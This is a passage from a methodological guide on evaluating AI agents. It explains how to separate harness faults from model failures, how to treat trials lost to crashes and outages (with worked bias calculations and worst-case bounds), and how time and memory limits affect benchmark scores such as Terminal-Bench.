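Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, report a clear case of a harness failure. Their agent controls a simulated robot arm and relies on a perception service to locate objects. When the service went offline during one test, the agent correctly reported that vision was down, but the checker marked the trial as a failure because the task was not done. In another incident, a dropped network connection sent the model requests to an unrelated program, which returned an authorisation error. Yang and Xu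 had also counted 30 trials in their first run as failures, although a connection error at the model provider had ended them.

They now treat every trial with a perception connection error as inconclusive, whatever its grade, and run it again. Applying the rule to passes as well as failures prevents bias. Suppose 500 trials have a true pass rate of 60%, and a harmless connection error occurs in 100 of them. An evaluator who dropped only the 40 failures among those 100 would report 300 passes in 460 trials, or 65.2%.

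A fault at a model provider can look like a decision by the model. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) had four agents each run one company in a supply chain and order goods every period. When a call to the model failed, the program entered an order of zero and logged a rule violation. This happened in 22 of 288 decisions by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 8 of 288 by GPT-6 Luna. Amar then separated failed calls from real violations, and in a second round each model had one real violation.

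GPT-6 Luna's failed calls were harness failures. The runner had exceeded a limit of 20 requests per minute, and the failures stopped once it stayed within that limit. DeepSeek's first-round failures came from a cap of 4,000 output tokens. Amar raised the cap to 12,000, but seven calls still failed because the model used all 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning and wrote no answer. Those seven are model failures if the measurand names the cap as one of its settings. The two causes would look the same in a log that recorded only "call failed", so Amar now records each failed call's cause, its output length and any time it waited for a rate limit.

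Automatic retries can hide a provider fault from the score, but they can also create a new fault. If the connection breaks just after an agent issues a refund, repeating the command may issue it twice. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, therefore retries connection errors a limited number of times but never automatically repeats an action with consequences.

The same event may also be part of the test. In later stages of one environment, Devanathan and colleagues deliberately make some writes to the ticketing system fail, and they restart the support agent's process mid-conversation. A well-built agent should recover. If it doesn't, the failure is the agent's, because the harness worked as specified.

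### Rerunning a trial with and without the fault

Finding a fault in a failed trial does not prove that the fault caused the failure. In an early draft, Amar attributed GPT-6 Luna's first-round results to failed calls, but results also differed greatly between rounds in the games where a fire stopped one supplier, and those games had no failed calls in either round. In one pair of games with the same settings and customer demand, a measure of how strongly one company's orders fluctuated was 8.0 the first time and 134.2 the second.

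A controlled rerun changes the suspected cause and keeps everything else fixed. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes DoVer, a method that does this inside a trial by editing an intermediate state and observing whether the failure goes away. The equivalent test for a harness fault restores the sandbox from just before the fault and lets the agent continue, once with the service working and once with it blocked.

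One rerun of each kind is seldom enough, because a pass after the repair may be luck. When Yang and Xu repeated an unchanged configuration, a task's outcome differed between two runs about 26% of the time.

Much of the evidence comes from trials with the fault left in place. Suppose the model solves a task half the time in a working harness. If the fault is harmless, five trials with the fault will all fail with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Five failures with the fault and several passes without it would therefore be good evidence that the fault prevents success. A single pass with the fault would show that it does not always prevent success.

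The method needs more trials on hard tasks. If the model solves a task only 10% of the time, it has a 59% chance of failing five trials in a row, and it takes 29 trials to bring the chance of failing all of them below 5%. For such tasks an evaluator will often be unable to tell whether a serious fault decided a trial's outcome, and will have to treat the trial as inconclusive.

### When the agent breaks its own sandbox

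An agent can run out of memory, delete a system file or cut off its own network connection. The runner may then record a container crash or a lost connection, just as it would if the harness had failed on its own.

In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) use timing to separate harness failures from model failures. The problem comes up constantly because their agents repair servers, databases and networks with full administrator rights. If something fails before the agent gets access, they retry the attempt without a score. Once the agent has access, they score the attempt whatever happens. A broken network route or an unreachable server counts against the agent through the checks it causes to fail. If the damage prevents the grader from running, the attempt receives zero.

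In one task, based on a real incident at a university computing centre, some agents repaired the broken trust between two systems but made another server unreachable. The grader gave them credit for the repair and failed them on end-to-end data retrieval. A rule that retried every attempt with an unreachable server would have given them another chance.

Retrying trials in which the agent wrecked its own sandbox can raise its score considerably. Suppose an agent passes 60% of its trials and wrecks its sandbox in another 10%. If an evaluator mistook the wrecks for infrastructure faults and reran those trials until the sandbox survived, they would report a pass rate of 0.60/0.90, or 66.7%.

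InfraBench's rule prevents this without requiring anyone to find the cause of a crash, but a machine that fails by itself while the agent is working can count against the agent. The rule therefore suits evaluations in which agents have a lot of control over their environment and the hardware is dependable. If provider outages are common, grading every trial after the first action would include many harness failures in the score.

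The evaluator can use the measurand to decide some of these cases more precisely. In the invented evaluation, the measurand specifies 4 GB of memory for each trial. If the sandbox stopped a program that had reached 4 GB, the agent used more than its allowance, and the trial is a model failure. If the program died at 3 GB, the harness failed to provide the specified memory. To tell the two apart, the evaluator needs a record of memory use over time as well as the exit status.

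### How far to trust the labels

Once the exit status is no help, someone has to read the transcript and judge, and readers disagree. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's κ (kappa), which discounts the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two readers agree, and p_e is the share expected if each reader assigned labels at random at their usual rates. The correction for chance is large when one label is rare. If two readers each call 10% of failed trials harness failures, their expected agreement by chance is 82% (0.1² + 0.9²), so agreeing on 90% of trials gives a κ of only 0.44.

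Shi and colleagues had two people label 200 failed trials for 12 kinds of failure, such as a wrong factual answer or an algorithmic bug. The pooled κ was 0.66, but it was below 0.5 for six of the 12 kinds. A model judge reached 0.51 against the human labels, and Shi and colleagues then used it to label 6,028 trials. Evaluators can use labels this noisy to see which failures are common, but they should not rely on a single label to exclude a particular trial from a score.

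Judges agree more closely with experts when they have better evidence. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of research agents into 45 patterns. A model that saw only the transcript, in a single call, reached a κ of 0.53 with the experts. A judging agent that could also open the code, logs and data files reached 0.75, and 0.83 when it only had to name the broader root cause. It still missed about a fifth of the patterns the experts had marked. The experts reached 0.85 with one another after five rounds of labelling in which they revised the categories until they agreed, so people applying the finished categories for the first time might do worse.

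Both studies mainly classified what agents had done wrong, so their figures are only a rough guide to how well a reader can tell a model failure from a harness failure. Telling them apart may be easier if the logs contain a clear error and harder if they contain nothing.

Automated failure attribution is a separate line of research on finding the step where a trial went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is the probability of naming that step. Agent accuracy, a looser measure for systems with several agents, is the probability of naming the right agent.

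*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, reports that even frontier models had very low step accuracy on Who&When, the first benchmark for locating the cause of a failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) adds that judging models can be unreliable on long transcripts and that human step labels are costly and often ambiguous. Among newer methods, AgentRx has a model write constraints that a correct trial should satisfy, checks every step against them and gives the judge a list of violations. According to *HPFA* (2026), AgenTracer gets its training labels by replaying trials with changes and by injecting faults, so the cause is known in advance.

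The definition is a bigger obstacle to separating model failures from harness failures than the methods' accuracy is. It treats a transcript as a sequence of agent outputs, one of which contains the decisive mistake. "The perception service was offline" is not a possible answer, so even a perfect method would attribute every harness failure to an agent. An evaluator should use such a tool only after the other checks have removed the harness faults, or extend it so that it can also attribute a failure to the environment.

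When their judging model reports that a support agent contained a certain rule, Devanathan and colleagues require it to quote the passage word for word. A program rejects the verdict if the exact text is not in the agent's files. The same check would suit labels for harness failures, with the judge required to quote the error from the log. It would catch invented quotations, but not real errors that the judge misread or overlooked.

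### Testing the harness without the model

Transcripts are ambiguous partly because nobody knows in advance what the model should have done. An evaluator can avoid that problem by replacing the model with something whose correct result is known.

A reference solution should always pass. Before releasing their benchmark, Devanathan and colleagues ran a scripted agent that followed the hidden rules, and it resolved every ticket through the live system. If a reference solution fails, that points to a missing dependency, a broken sandbox or a defective grader. Repeating the test helps find intermittent faults. If three runs of each of the 100 tasks in the invented evaluation all passed, the average failure rate for such runs would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

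However, a reference solution usually finishes quickly and never calls the model. Running it cannot reveal rate limits, or faults that appear only after an hour of work or when many trials run at once. It also cannot reveal a grader that rejects correct solutions that differ from the reference.

An agent that does nothing should fail every task whose starting state is not already correct. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a case in which an agent that returned nothing counted as successful, although it could neither look up information nor interpret ticket rules. Running a do-nothing agent finds graders that reward an untouched sandbox. It cannot find faults that lower scores, because a completely broken harness would also fail that agent on every task. An evaluator therefore needs to run the reference solution as well.

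Replaying a recorded trial tests the harness on a real agent's actions without calling the model again. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, replayed trials from τ-bench, where agents serve customers by changing a database. The benchmark's grader finds the correct final state by resetting the database and carrying out the reference solution in it, and then leaves the result there. The benchmark's own runner records the agent's database before the reset, so this does not affect the first score. Chen's harness graded each trial again after the session ended, so it often compared the reference solution with itself.

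When Chen replayed the recorded actions in a clean database, the number of trials with a correct database fell from 4,194 to 2,883 out of 4,320. Overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each agent lost between 24 and 34 points, enough to change which one came first. Reading failed transcripts would not have revealed this fault, because it turned failures into passes.

A replay cannot show what the agent would have done if a tool had returned a different output. It can also go wrong, for example when a tool's output depends on the current time. Chen therefore compared the tools' outputs as well as the final database.

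The remaining test is to add defects to the harness on purpose and see whether the checks detect them. Chen introduced seven classes of defect into three test targets and ran eight checks. Five tested whether the state stayed intact, and three had known answers. The checks detected 54 of the 57 combinations that Chen counted as separable and raised no false alarms. The three misses were all the same defect, one on each target, in which a program caught an error and discarded it. None of the checks could detect a grader that compared numbers too leniently.

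Devanathan and colleagues made small changes to each expected result, protected record and required or forbidden action, and confirmed that their grader rejected every altered version. Such tests measure how well the checks detect faults that somebody thought of, but not how well they detect other kinds. The checks may also be hard to reuse, since Chen's method did not transfer to a second, independently written benchmark.

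### The 190 failures in the invented evaluation

If the evaluator reads the transcripts of all 190 graded failures alongside the service logs and finds no hidden fault in the sandbox, the tools or the link to the model, the correction for hidden faults, δ_hidden, is zero.

Had the evaluator read only 60 transcripts, chosen at random, finding no fault would have been weaker evidence. If a share q of the failures contained hidden faults, the chance of seeing none in n transcripts would be (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives q ≈ 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 60 transcripts the limit is 3/60, or 5% of the failures. (The rule assumes a very large number of failures to draw from. With only 190, the exact limit is seven failures, or 3.7%.)

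Five percent of 190 is 9.5 trials. If all of them would have passed in a working harness, the score would be too low by 9.5/475, or 2.0 percentage points. An evaluator who assumes a rectangular distribution from 0 to 2.0 points would raise the score by 1.0 point and enter a standard uncertainty of 1.0/√3, or 0.6 points.

Reading all 190 transcripts removes the sampling uncertainty but not the chance that the readers overlooked something. The evaluator can test the readers by mixing in transcripts from trials with injected faults. If they recognized all 20 such transcripts, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 15% on their miss rate, at least for faults of the same kinds. Here the evaluator judges the remaining uncertainty negligible and enters 0.0 points for hidden faults. Correct solutions that the tests rejected, and faults that may have produced some of the 285 passes, belong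 under δ_grading instead.

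## Trials lost to crashes and outages

*Benchmarks as Software* excluded roughly 27% of Terminal-Bench trials for infrastructure errors, and *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up existing programs, lost a similar share of its runs. Eight agents attempted 32 tasks three times each, so the evaluators needed 768 scored runs, but they recorded 1,195. Of these, 215 ended because calls to the model provider failed, 108 were cancelled, 18 ended in runtime errors and four ended for unclear reasons, for a total of 29% of all runs. Other evaluations lost far fewer trials. Zeng, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Group of Skills*, lost 45 of 7,830 trials on one benchmark, or 0.6%, and *AGIBenchmark* (2026) lost none of 1,080.

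How an evaluator treats missing trials hardly matters when 0.6% of trials are missing, but it can change the score substantially when more than a quarter are.

### Exclude, rerun, score zero or declare incomplete

Zeng and colleagues exclude a trial if a provider outage, an environment crash or a logging failure left it without a valid outcome, and they do not fill in a value. They lost between 7 and 11 of 1,566 trials for each method they compared. They list no losses on two other benchmarks, but they reran trials there whose environment had failed at the start and reported only the final status, so a reported zero does not necessarily mean that nothing crashed.

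*Accelerate Bench* replaced each trial lost to a crash or outage with a new run or a continuation of the interrupted one. When an agent had more than three eligible runs of a task, the evaluators scored the three most recent and excluded the rest, 65 runs in total. Choosing by date keeps evaluators from picking the runs with the best results, provided they set the rule in advance.

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a crashed episode a score of zero and does not rerun it. The benchmark measures how much agents gain from remembering earlier sessions, so its main result is the difference between scores with and without memory. If crashes hit a random 10% of episodes in both conditions, scoring them zero shrinks a true gain of 0.20 to 0.18 but does not reverse it. Comparisons between agents are less reliable because the agents handle failed model calls differently. Hermes makes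 up to three attempts at a failed call, whereas the code connecting ZeroClaw to the benchmark adds no retries. A brief outage may therefore give ZeroClaw a zero for an episode that Hermes could complete by retrying.

A crash should score zero if the measurand is how the whole system behaved, including the harness. Someone deciding whether to rely on a deployed agent may want to measure this, since a crash leaves the work undone whatever its cause. The measurand in the invented evaluation assumes a working harness, so scoring a crash as zero can be an error there.

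Some evaluators do not report a complete result when infrastructure failures persist. Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ThunderSync*, allow a retry only after an infrastructure fault, with the same task and random seed, and keep a record of every retry. If a task stays unavailable, they call the evaluation incomplete and keep the task in the denominator. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, plan to label a combination of task, model, scaffold and settings "not comparable" if its infrastructure failures keep recurring. The label shows which results are missing, but averaging over the remaining combinations leaves out the ones that crash most.

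Evaluators can also follow a policy they did not choose. *Rollout Cards* (2026) reports an audit of the code in public repositories for evaluating and training models. FastChat, the reference software for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, assigns −1 when a judging model's reply has no readable rating, and a later script drops those values before averaging. A reward program in another repository scores such a reply as zero, which lowers the average.

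The table shows the results of applying the policies to the invented evaluation, which lost 25 of its 500 trials (5%), and to a similar one that lost 27%. In both, 60% of the graded trials passed. In the row for reruns, 40% of the replacement trials are assumed to pass.

| Policy | Score with 5% lost | Score with 27% lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude lost trials | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Rerun lost trials | 59.0% | 54.6% |
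| Score lost trials as zero | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| Declare the result incomplete | No single score | No single score |

The choice can also change a ranking. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, tested seven models with a scaffold in which the model writes the program that controls its own next step. O'Connor excluded one software-repair task because its container failed to build for every model, which keeps the comparison fair but reduces it to 31 tasks. All other trials with errors stayed in the denominator. On 32 Terminal-Bench tasks, the error rate ranged from 15.6% to 40.6%. The last column of the next table shows three of the models' scores with those trials removed, assuming none of the removed trials had passed.

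| Model | Tasks solved | Trials with errors | Score with errors kept | Score with errors excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 | 5 | 53.1% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 6 | 53.1% | 65.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13 | 13 | 40.6% | 68.4% |

Excluding the errors would move Claude Fable 5 from a tie for third place to first. But the errors include timeouts and faulty programs that the models wrote, so O'Connor had good reason to keep them.

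### When exclusion is harmless

A lost trial is a missing value. It would have passed or failed in a working harness, but nobody saw which. Let ℓ be the share of trials lost, p_g the pass rate of the graded trials, and p_l the pass rate the lost trials would have had. The pass rate over all trials is then

p = (1 − ℓ)p_g + ℓp_l

Excluding the lost trials gives a pass rate of p_g, which is too high by ℓ(p_g − p_l), so it is correct only if the lost trials would have passed as often as the others. Scoring them as zero gives (1 − ℓ)p_g, which is too low by ℓp_l, so it is correct only if they would all have failed. In the example with 27% of trials lost and p_l = 40%, exclusion gives a rate 5.4 points too high, and zero-scoring gives one 10.8 points too low.

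Data are missing completely at random when the loss is unrelated to the values, both observed and missing. Trials lost because an access key expired before their batch started come close to this if the batch is a random mix of tasks. If the runner works through the tasks from easy to hard, an expired key removes mostly hard ones.

Losses that depend on the task are a milder problem, because the evaluator knows which tasks they came from. Suppose the 25 lost trials in the invented evaluation came from 25 different tasks, all hard. The agent passed 20 of the 100 remaining attempts at those tasks and 265 of the 375 attempts at the others. Pooling the remaining trials puts too little weight on the hard tasks and gives a pass rate of 60.0%. Averaging the pass rates of the 100 tasks gives 58.0%. This removes the bias if, within each task, a trial's chance of being lost did not depend on whether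 the agent would have passed it.

The chance of losing a trial to a crash or outage is often related to how well the agent is doing. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), a study of agents that play puzzle games, points out that an agent that struggles with a game usually runs longer than one that quickly finds a solution, so it has more time to encounter an outage, a host failure or a usage limit.

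A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose successful attempts at a task take 20 minutes, failed attempts take an hour, and interruptions arrive at random at an average of 0.3 per hour. A successful attempt escapes interruption with probability e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, and a failed one with probability e^(−0.3), or 74.1%. If the agent really solves the task half the time, its pass rate among finished attempts is

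0.905/(0.905 + 0.741) = 55.0%

The interruptions were random in time and exclusion still added five points.

Memory use can have a similar effect. An agent that starts many processes at once is more likely to crash its host than one that works step by step, so two equally able models may lose different shares of their trials. *Accelerate Bench* reduces this problem by counting a run that exceeds its memory limit as the agent's failure. Comparing loss rates between agents is a simple way to check for such problems. Zeng and colleagues report 7 to 11 losses per method, a difference that chance could explain. Even equal loss rates are only weak reassurance, because every agent may be losing its hardest trials.

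### Why rerunning can keep the bias

Rerunning lost trials restores each task's intended weight, which corrects for hard tasks crashing more often. Within a task, though, crashes can still remove more of the attempts that would have failed. In the example with 20-minute successes and hour-long failures, restarting each interrupted attempt until one finishes samples only from attempts that finish, and 55.0% of those pass. On average, the score is the same as when lost trials are excluded.

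Replacing only the interrupted trials can bias the score. To avoid this, the puzzle-game study discards a whole block of 25 games if a technical failure makes any one of them unrecoverable, and runs all 25 again. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) follows the same rule. The rule works well when a single event would have stopped the block whatever the agents did. Suppose all the trials start together and the host reboots after 30 minutes, when the successful half have finished and the failing half have not. If the evaluator replaces only the interrupted trials, half of the replacements pass, and the expected score is 75%. Rerunning the whole block gives the correct expected score of 50%. The puzzle-game study used the rule once, after a host reboot.

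Counting only blocks in which all 25 trials finish does not help when interruptions strike each trial independently. The trials in those blocks still come from the attempts that finish, and 55.0% of those attempts pass. The rule would also waste most of the trials, because an attempt in the example finishes with probability 82.3%, so only about one block in 131 would be complete.

Resuming an interrupted attempt from its last saved state avoids the bias, because the result still includes the difficult beginning. *Accelerate Bench* replaced 13 interrupted runs with continuations. Resuming requires a copy of both the sandbox and the scaffold's context from shortly before the interruption.

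Trials that crash before the agent's first action are safe to rerun individually, because the agent's behaviour cannot have influenced the crash. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* reran three complete Terminal-Bench blocks because slow container startup had kept some tasks from starting. Rerunning only those tasks would have required fewer trials and would not have favoured easy attempts.

### Worst-case bounds

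An evaluator who cannot recover the lost trials can still work out how much they could matter. *AGIBenchmark* prescribes a simple method for any trial that remains unscorable after a rerun, which is to compute the score once with the trial as a failure and once with it as a success. Since p_l must lie between 0 and 1,

(1 − ℓ)p_g ≤ p ≤ (1 − ℓ)p_g + ℓ

With 27% of trials lost and 60% of the rest passed, counting every lost trial as a failure gives a lower bound of 0.73 × 60%, or 43.8%. Counting every lost trial as a pass adds 27 points, for an upper bound of 70.8%. These bounds hold whatever caused the losses, but they cover only the uncertainty from missing outcomes, not the ordinary variation between repeated runs.

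The distance between the bounds is always ℓ, so running more trials does not reduce it if the harness keeps losing the same share. When that share is small, the bounds are close together. *From Evidence to Action* left 11 of the 2,073 runs in its supplementary experiments unscored, so its bounds for that whole set would be 0.5 percentage points apart.

When two agents are compared, lost trials from either one add uncertainty to the difference between their pass rates. Suppose agent A passed 60% of its graded trials and agent B passed 50%. If each lost 5% of its trials to crashes and outages, A's lead is between 4.5 and 14.5 points, so A is ahead however the lost trials would have turned out. If each lost 27%, the lead could be anywhere from −19.7 to 34.3 points.

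Recovering a random sample of the lost trials narrows the bounds. Suppose an evaluation lost 270 of 1,000 trials, and the evaluator obtains outcomes for 50 of the 270, chosen at random. If 20 pass, the estimate of p_l is 40%, with a standard uncertainty of √(0.4 × 0.6/50), or 6.9 points, and an approximate 95% interval from 26.4% to 53.6%. Putting the ends of this interval into the formula for p gives a score between 50.9% and 58.3%. The gap shrinks from 27 points to about 7, although the new limits hold with approximately 95% confidence rather than certainty.

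The sample must be random, because the trials that are easiest to recover may also be the easiest to pass. Some of the recovered trials may crash again. If 10 of the 50 did, counting all 10 first as failures and then as passes would add another 5.4 points to the gap.

A fresh rerun may also end differently from how the interrupted attempt would have ended. In the reboot example, half of the fresh attempts would pass, although every interrupted attempt was going to fail. If what happened during an attempt may have affected whether it was lost, the evaluator should resume the sampled trials from saved states. Without saved states, the evaluator can instead rerun a random sample of all the trials, finished and lost, in a more reliable harness and use only the new results.

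### Are the bounds too pessimistic?

When 60% of the completed trials passed, it is unlikely that the lost trials would all have passed or all have failed. An interval from 43.8% to 70.8% may also be so wide that readers ignore it and quote 60% instead.

The bounds are defensible because they state only what follows from the graded trials and do not forecast the score. Narrowing them requires a further reason. An evaluator with grounds to think that between 30% and 60% of the lost trials would have passed can report a score between 51.9% and 60.0%, and readers can judge those grounds. Excluding the lost trials requires a much stronger assumption, that p_l equals p_g exactly, which evaluators who exclude trials seldom state.

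The objection is reasonable when many trials are lost. A score whose bounds are 27 points apart is of little use for choosing between models, and the evaluator would do better to repair the harness and repeat the trials. When only a few percent of trials are lost, the bounds are narrow enough to include directly in an uncertainty budget.

### The 25 lost trials in the invented evaluation

Counting the 25 lost trials as failures gives 57.0%, as before, and counting them as passes gives 310/500, or 62.0%. The evaluator assumes a rectangular distribution between these limits. Its midpoint is 59.5%, so the correction δ_lost to the observed 60.0% is −0.5 points. The standard uncertainty is the half-width of 2.5 points divided by √3, or 1.44 points.

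This is a cautious choice. If each lost trial had an independent 60% chance of passing, the number of passes among the 25 would have a standard deviation of only 2.4 trials, or 0.49 points of the score. But that calculation holds only if the crashes were unrelated to the outcomes, which the evaluator has not established.

The logs might justify a smaller figure. Suppose they show that 15 of the 25 trials crashed during setup, before the agent had done anything. The evaluator could safely rerun those 15. If nine passed, the bounds would tighten to 58.8% and 60.8%, and the standard uncertainty would fall to 0.58 points. Without such reruns, the entry for lost trials stays at 1.44 points.

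## Time, memory and tool limits

Trials that reach a time limit usually leave work that the grader can mark, so they receive an ordinary grade. That grade may depend on the limit as much as on the model. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that more than half of all failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the command-line benchmark, ended at the time limit. Whether such a trial should count against the model depends on which limit the agent reached and on whether the harness provided the promised resources.

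### Limits on trials, calls and machines

An agent works under several limits at once. In Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench, each task's settings file sets separate time limits for the agent, the grader and the sandbox build, along with caps on processors, memory and disk space. Evaluators often add limits on each command and each request to the model.

| Limit | Example | What happens when the agent reaches it |
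|---|---|---|
| Whole trial | 1 hour | The runner stops the agent, and the grader marks what is there |
| One tool call | 180 seconds | The command ends with an error, and the agent can continue |
| One model call | 90 minutes | The reply is lost, and the evaluator may rerun the trial |
| Memory | 4 GB | The system kills a program or the whole sandbox |
| Processors | 2 cores | Nothing stops, but the work takes longer |

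The limits on tool and model calls are those used in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The researchers reran every trial in which a model call timed out, so those timeouts did not affect their results.

AISI's *setting limits*, a documentation page for its Inspect evaluation software, suggests a time limit on tool calls that run shell commands, so that one runaway command cannot use up the time for the whole trial. But under a three-minute limit, an agent that starts a four-minute compilation gets an error even if the trial has hours left, unless it runs the compilation in the background.

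The caps also interact. Using fewer processors slows the work and causes more timeouts, but using more can exhaust the memory. In one Terminal-Bench task, parallel compilation ran out of memory because the sandbox showed too many cores. The AI company Z.ai fixed this by reducing the number of cores visible to the task.

The same settings file can produce different limits. Harbor applies processor and memory caps differently depending on the sandbox provider, according to its *Managing Resources*. Prime Intellect, whose software can also run Harbor tasks, ignores their time limits by default because enforcing them would confuse a model's capability with the speed of the system serving it. Inspect also ignores the agent's time limit when it runs Harbor tasks, according to Meridian Labs' *Task Format*. Two scores for the same model and scaffold on the same tasks may therefore come from one evaluation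 with a 15-minute limit and another with none.

### When speed is part of the score

The invented evaluation gives each attempt one hour on two processor cores. Speed is part of the measurand, so an agent that spends its hour on a method that is too slow has failed. But suppose other sandboxes were overloading the same host, and a compilation that should have taken 20 minutes took 40. The agent did not get a full hour on two cores. If it would have finished with the missing 20 minutes, the timeout is a harness failure.

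A limit can also be too low for a valid solution to finish consistently. In its notes on version 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that eight tasks in version 2.0 had too few resources for at least one valid approach, either the reference solution or a frontier model's, to do so. It makes more sense to treat the resulting failures as harness failures and raise the limit than to accept a true pass rate close to zero, because a task that stops its own reference solution does not test what its designer intended.

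Time spent waiting for the model is harder to classify. Some of it depends on how fast the model writes, which matters to anyone who uses it, but delays can also come from a queue at the provider, which is not a property of the model. If a trial with a one-hour limit makes 100 model calls of 20 seconds each, the calls take 33 minutes and leave 27 for running commands. At 30 seconds each, they take 50 minutes and leave 10.

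Inspect offers a "working limit" that excludes time the agent spends waiting for a shared resource or waiting to retry after a rate limit. According to AISI's *inspect ai.util*, the limit also excludes work done during a wait, such as a parallel tool call, so it can undercount working time. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of computer-use agents, instead records the environment's time separately from the agent's time, which includes its model requests.

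The same delay can slow one agent much more than another. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. At the shorter time limits tested, the median run with a GPT model spent 93 to 99% of its time in model calls, compared with 32 to 73% for the Claude models. A slow provider would therefore delay the GPT models more than the Claude models, and a slow sandbox would do the reverse.

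### Grading unfinished work

Evaluators follow different rules for trials that reach the time limit. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests data-science agents, records a timeout even if the agent has already produced a submission file. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) stops software repair attempts after two hours and counts them as unresolved. *CLOSER-Bench* (2026), a hardware-design benchmark, keeps a timed-out trial if the agent left a patch that the grader can score, and also reports the timeout.

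*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) stops agents after five hours and grades whatever they have produced. Only 3.8% of runs reached the limit, and they averaged 20.7 out of 100, compared with 33.2 for the others. Scoring the timed-out runs as zero would have lowered the overall mean by 0.8 points. How timeouts are scored matters more when they are common and agents often finish the work before time runs out. On Terminal-Bench, failing every timeout would have discarded the 11.8% of timed-out runs that passed.

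### Terminal-Bench with up to 32 times as long

Terminal-Bench 2.0 gave agents between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes, according to McFadyen and colleagues. *Benchmarks as Software* found that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, timeouts made up 68% of failed trials with the scaffold Claude Code but only 18% with Gemini CLI. Each scaffold ran with a different set of models, so the scaffolds alone do not explain the difference. An agent can also have a high share with few timeouts. If it fails 10 trials in 100 and seven of them time out, its share is 70%.

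To test how much the limit mattered, the researchers raised it to up to 32 times the original for some agents. At the standard limit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2, and the smaller GPT 5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher. With the longer limits, the gap disappeared for GPT 5.4 and fell to 5 points for GPT 5.4 mini.

Most of Codex's advantage was therefore speed. That matters to someone who needs the work done in 15 minutes, but it doesn't mean the models can solve far more tasks with Codex than with Terminus-2. A scaffold effect measured at one time limit may not hold at another.

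Even at the largest time budget, the agents left some tasks unsolved, although timeouts were rare except among the small Qwen 3.5 models. The agents also needed different amounts of time to reach their best results. GLM 5.1 solved a large share of the tasks at much smaller budgets than the other agents, so a tight limit favours it.

Z.ai adapted all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 to run properly with Claude Code. It reduced the visible cores in the task described above and installed a utility whose absence had crashed the agent. Z.ai reported that these environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%, a gain of 5.5 points, or about five tasks. The gain combines the effects of missing software and resource limits, so it is not an estimate for memory or processors alone.

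### How much headroom to allow

For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the maintainers adopted a rule that tasks with too little time, memory or processing power should get at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed. If they took 10 minutes, for example, the agent should get at least 15. The margin keeps a correct solution from failing because a machine was slightly slow.

The revision changed the memory cap on seven tasks, the time limit on four and the processor cap on two, and some tasks needed several changes. The effect of resource limits is easier to see in the three tasks where nothing else changed. The average pass rate across agents rose from 75.0% to 86.7% on a task about cracking an archive's password, from 15.0% to 18.3% on another and from 8.3% to 10.0% on the third. The two smaller increases could easily be chance.

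Modest gains are plausible, because the rule guarantees only that a task is possible. An agent has to explore, recover from mistakes and wait for the model, as well as carry out the steps already worked out in the reference solution, so 1.5 times the reference solution's time may be far too little. *Benchmarks as Software* defends the rule as a way to keep each task about as difficult as its contributor intended. Tuning every limit separately would require repeated experiments and add another subjective choice.

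For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench maintainers ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than agents were likely to need, then chose settings that would not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the maximum output length. Claude Sonnet 5 still timed out sometimes. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

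Generous limits make a score much less sensitive to slow machines, but they also change what the score measures. Speed matters under a 15-minute limit but hardly at all under an eight-hour one. The maintainers therefore treat a change in the agent's resources as a new major version that requires rerunning the trials. For users who care about speed, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends plotting success against the deadline and stating the hardware and computing limits.

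Headroom also works only for tasks that have an end. On OWE-Bench, agents improve a design or program as far as they can, with no pass mark at which to stop. The time limits range from 4 to 18 hours, and every model that Cole and colleagues tested at several limits was still improving at the longest one.

### Finding the sensitivity with a budget sweep

A budget sweep repeats an evaluation at several limits while keeping everything else the same. Harbor has separate multipliers for the time limits of the agent, the grader and the setup, so an evaluator can double the agent's time limit without changing the others.

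Cole and colleagues ran six models at eight time limits, doubling from 1/128 of the full time to the full time. The table gives some of the results for five of the models. A score of 0 matches the solution the agent starts from, and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable score.

| Model | 1/128 of the time | 1/8 | 1/2 | Full time | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
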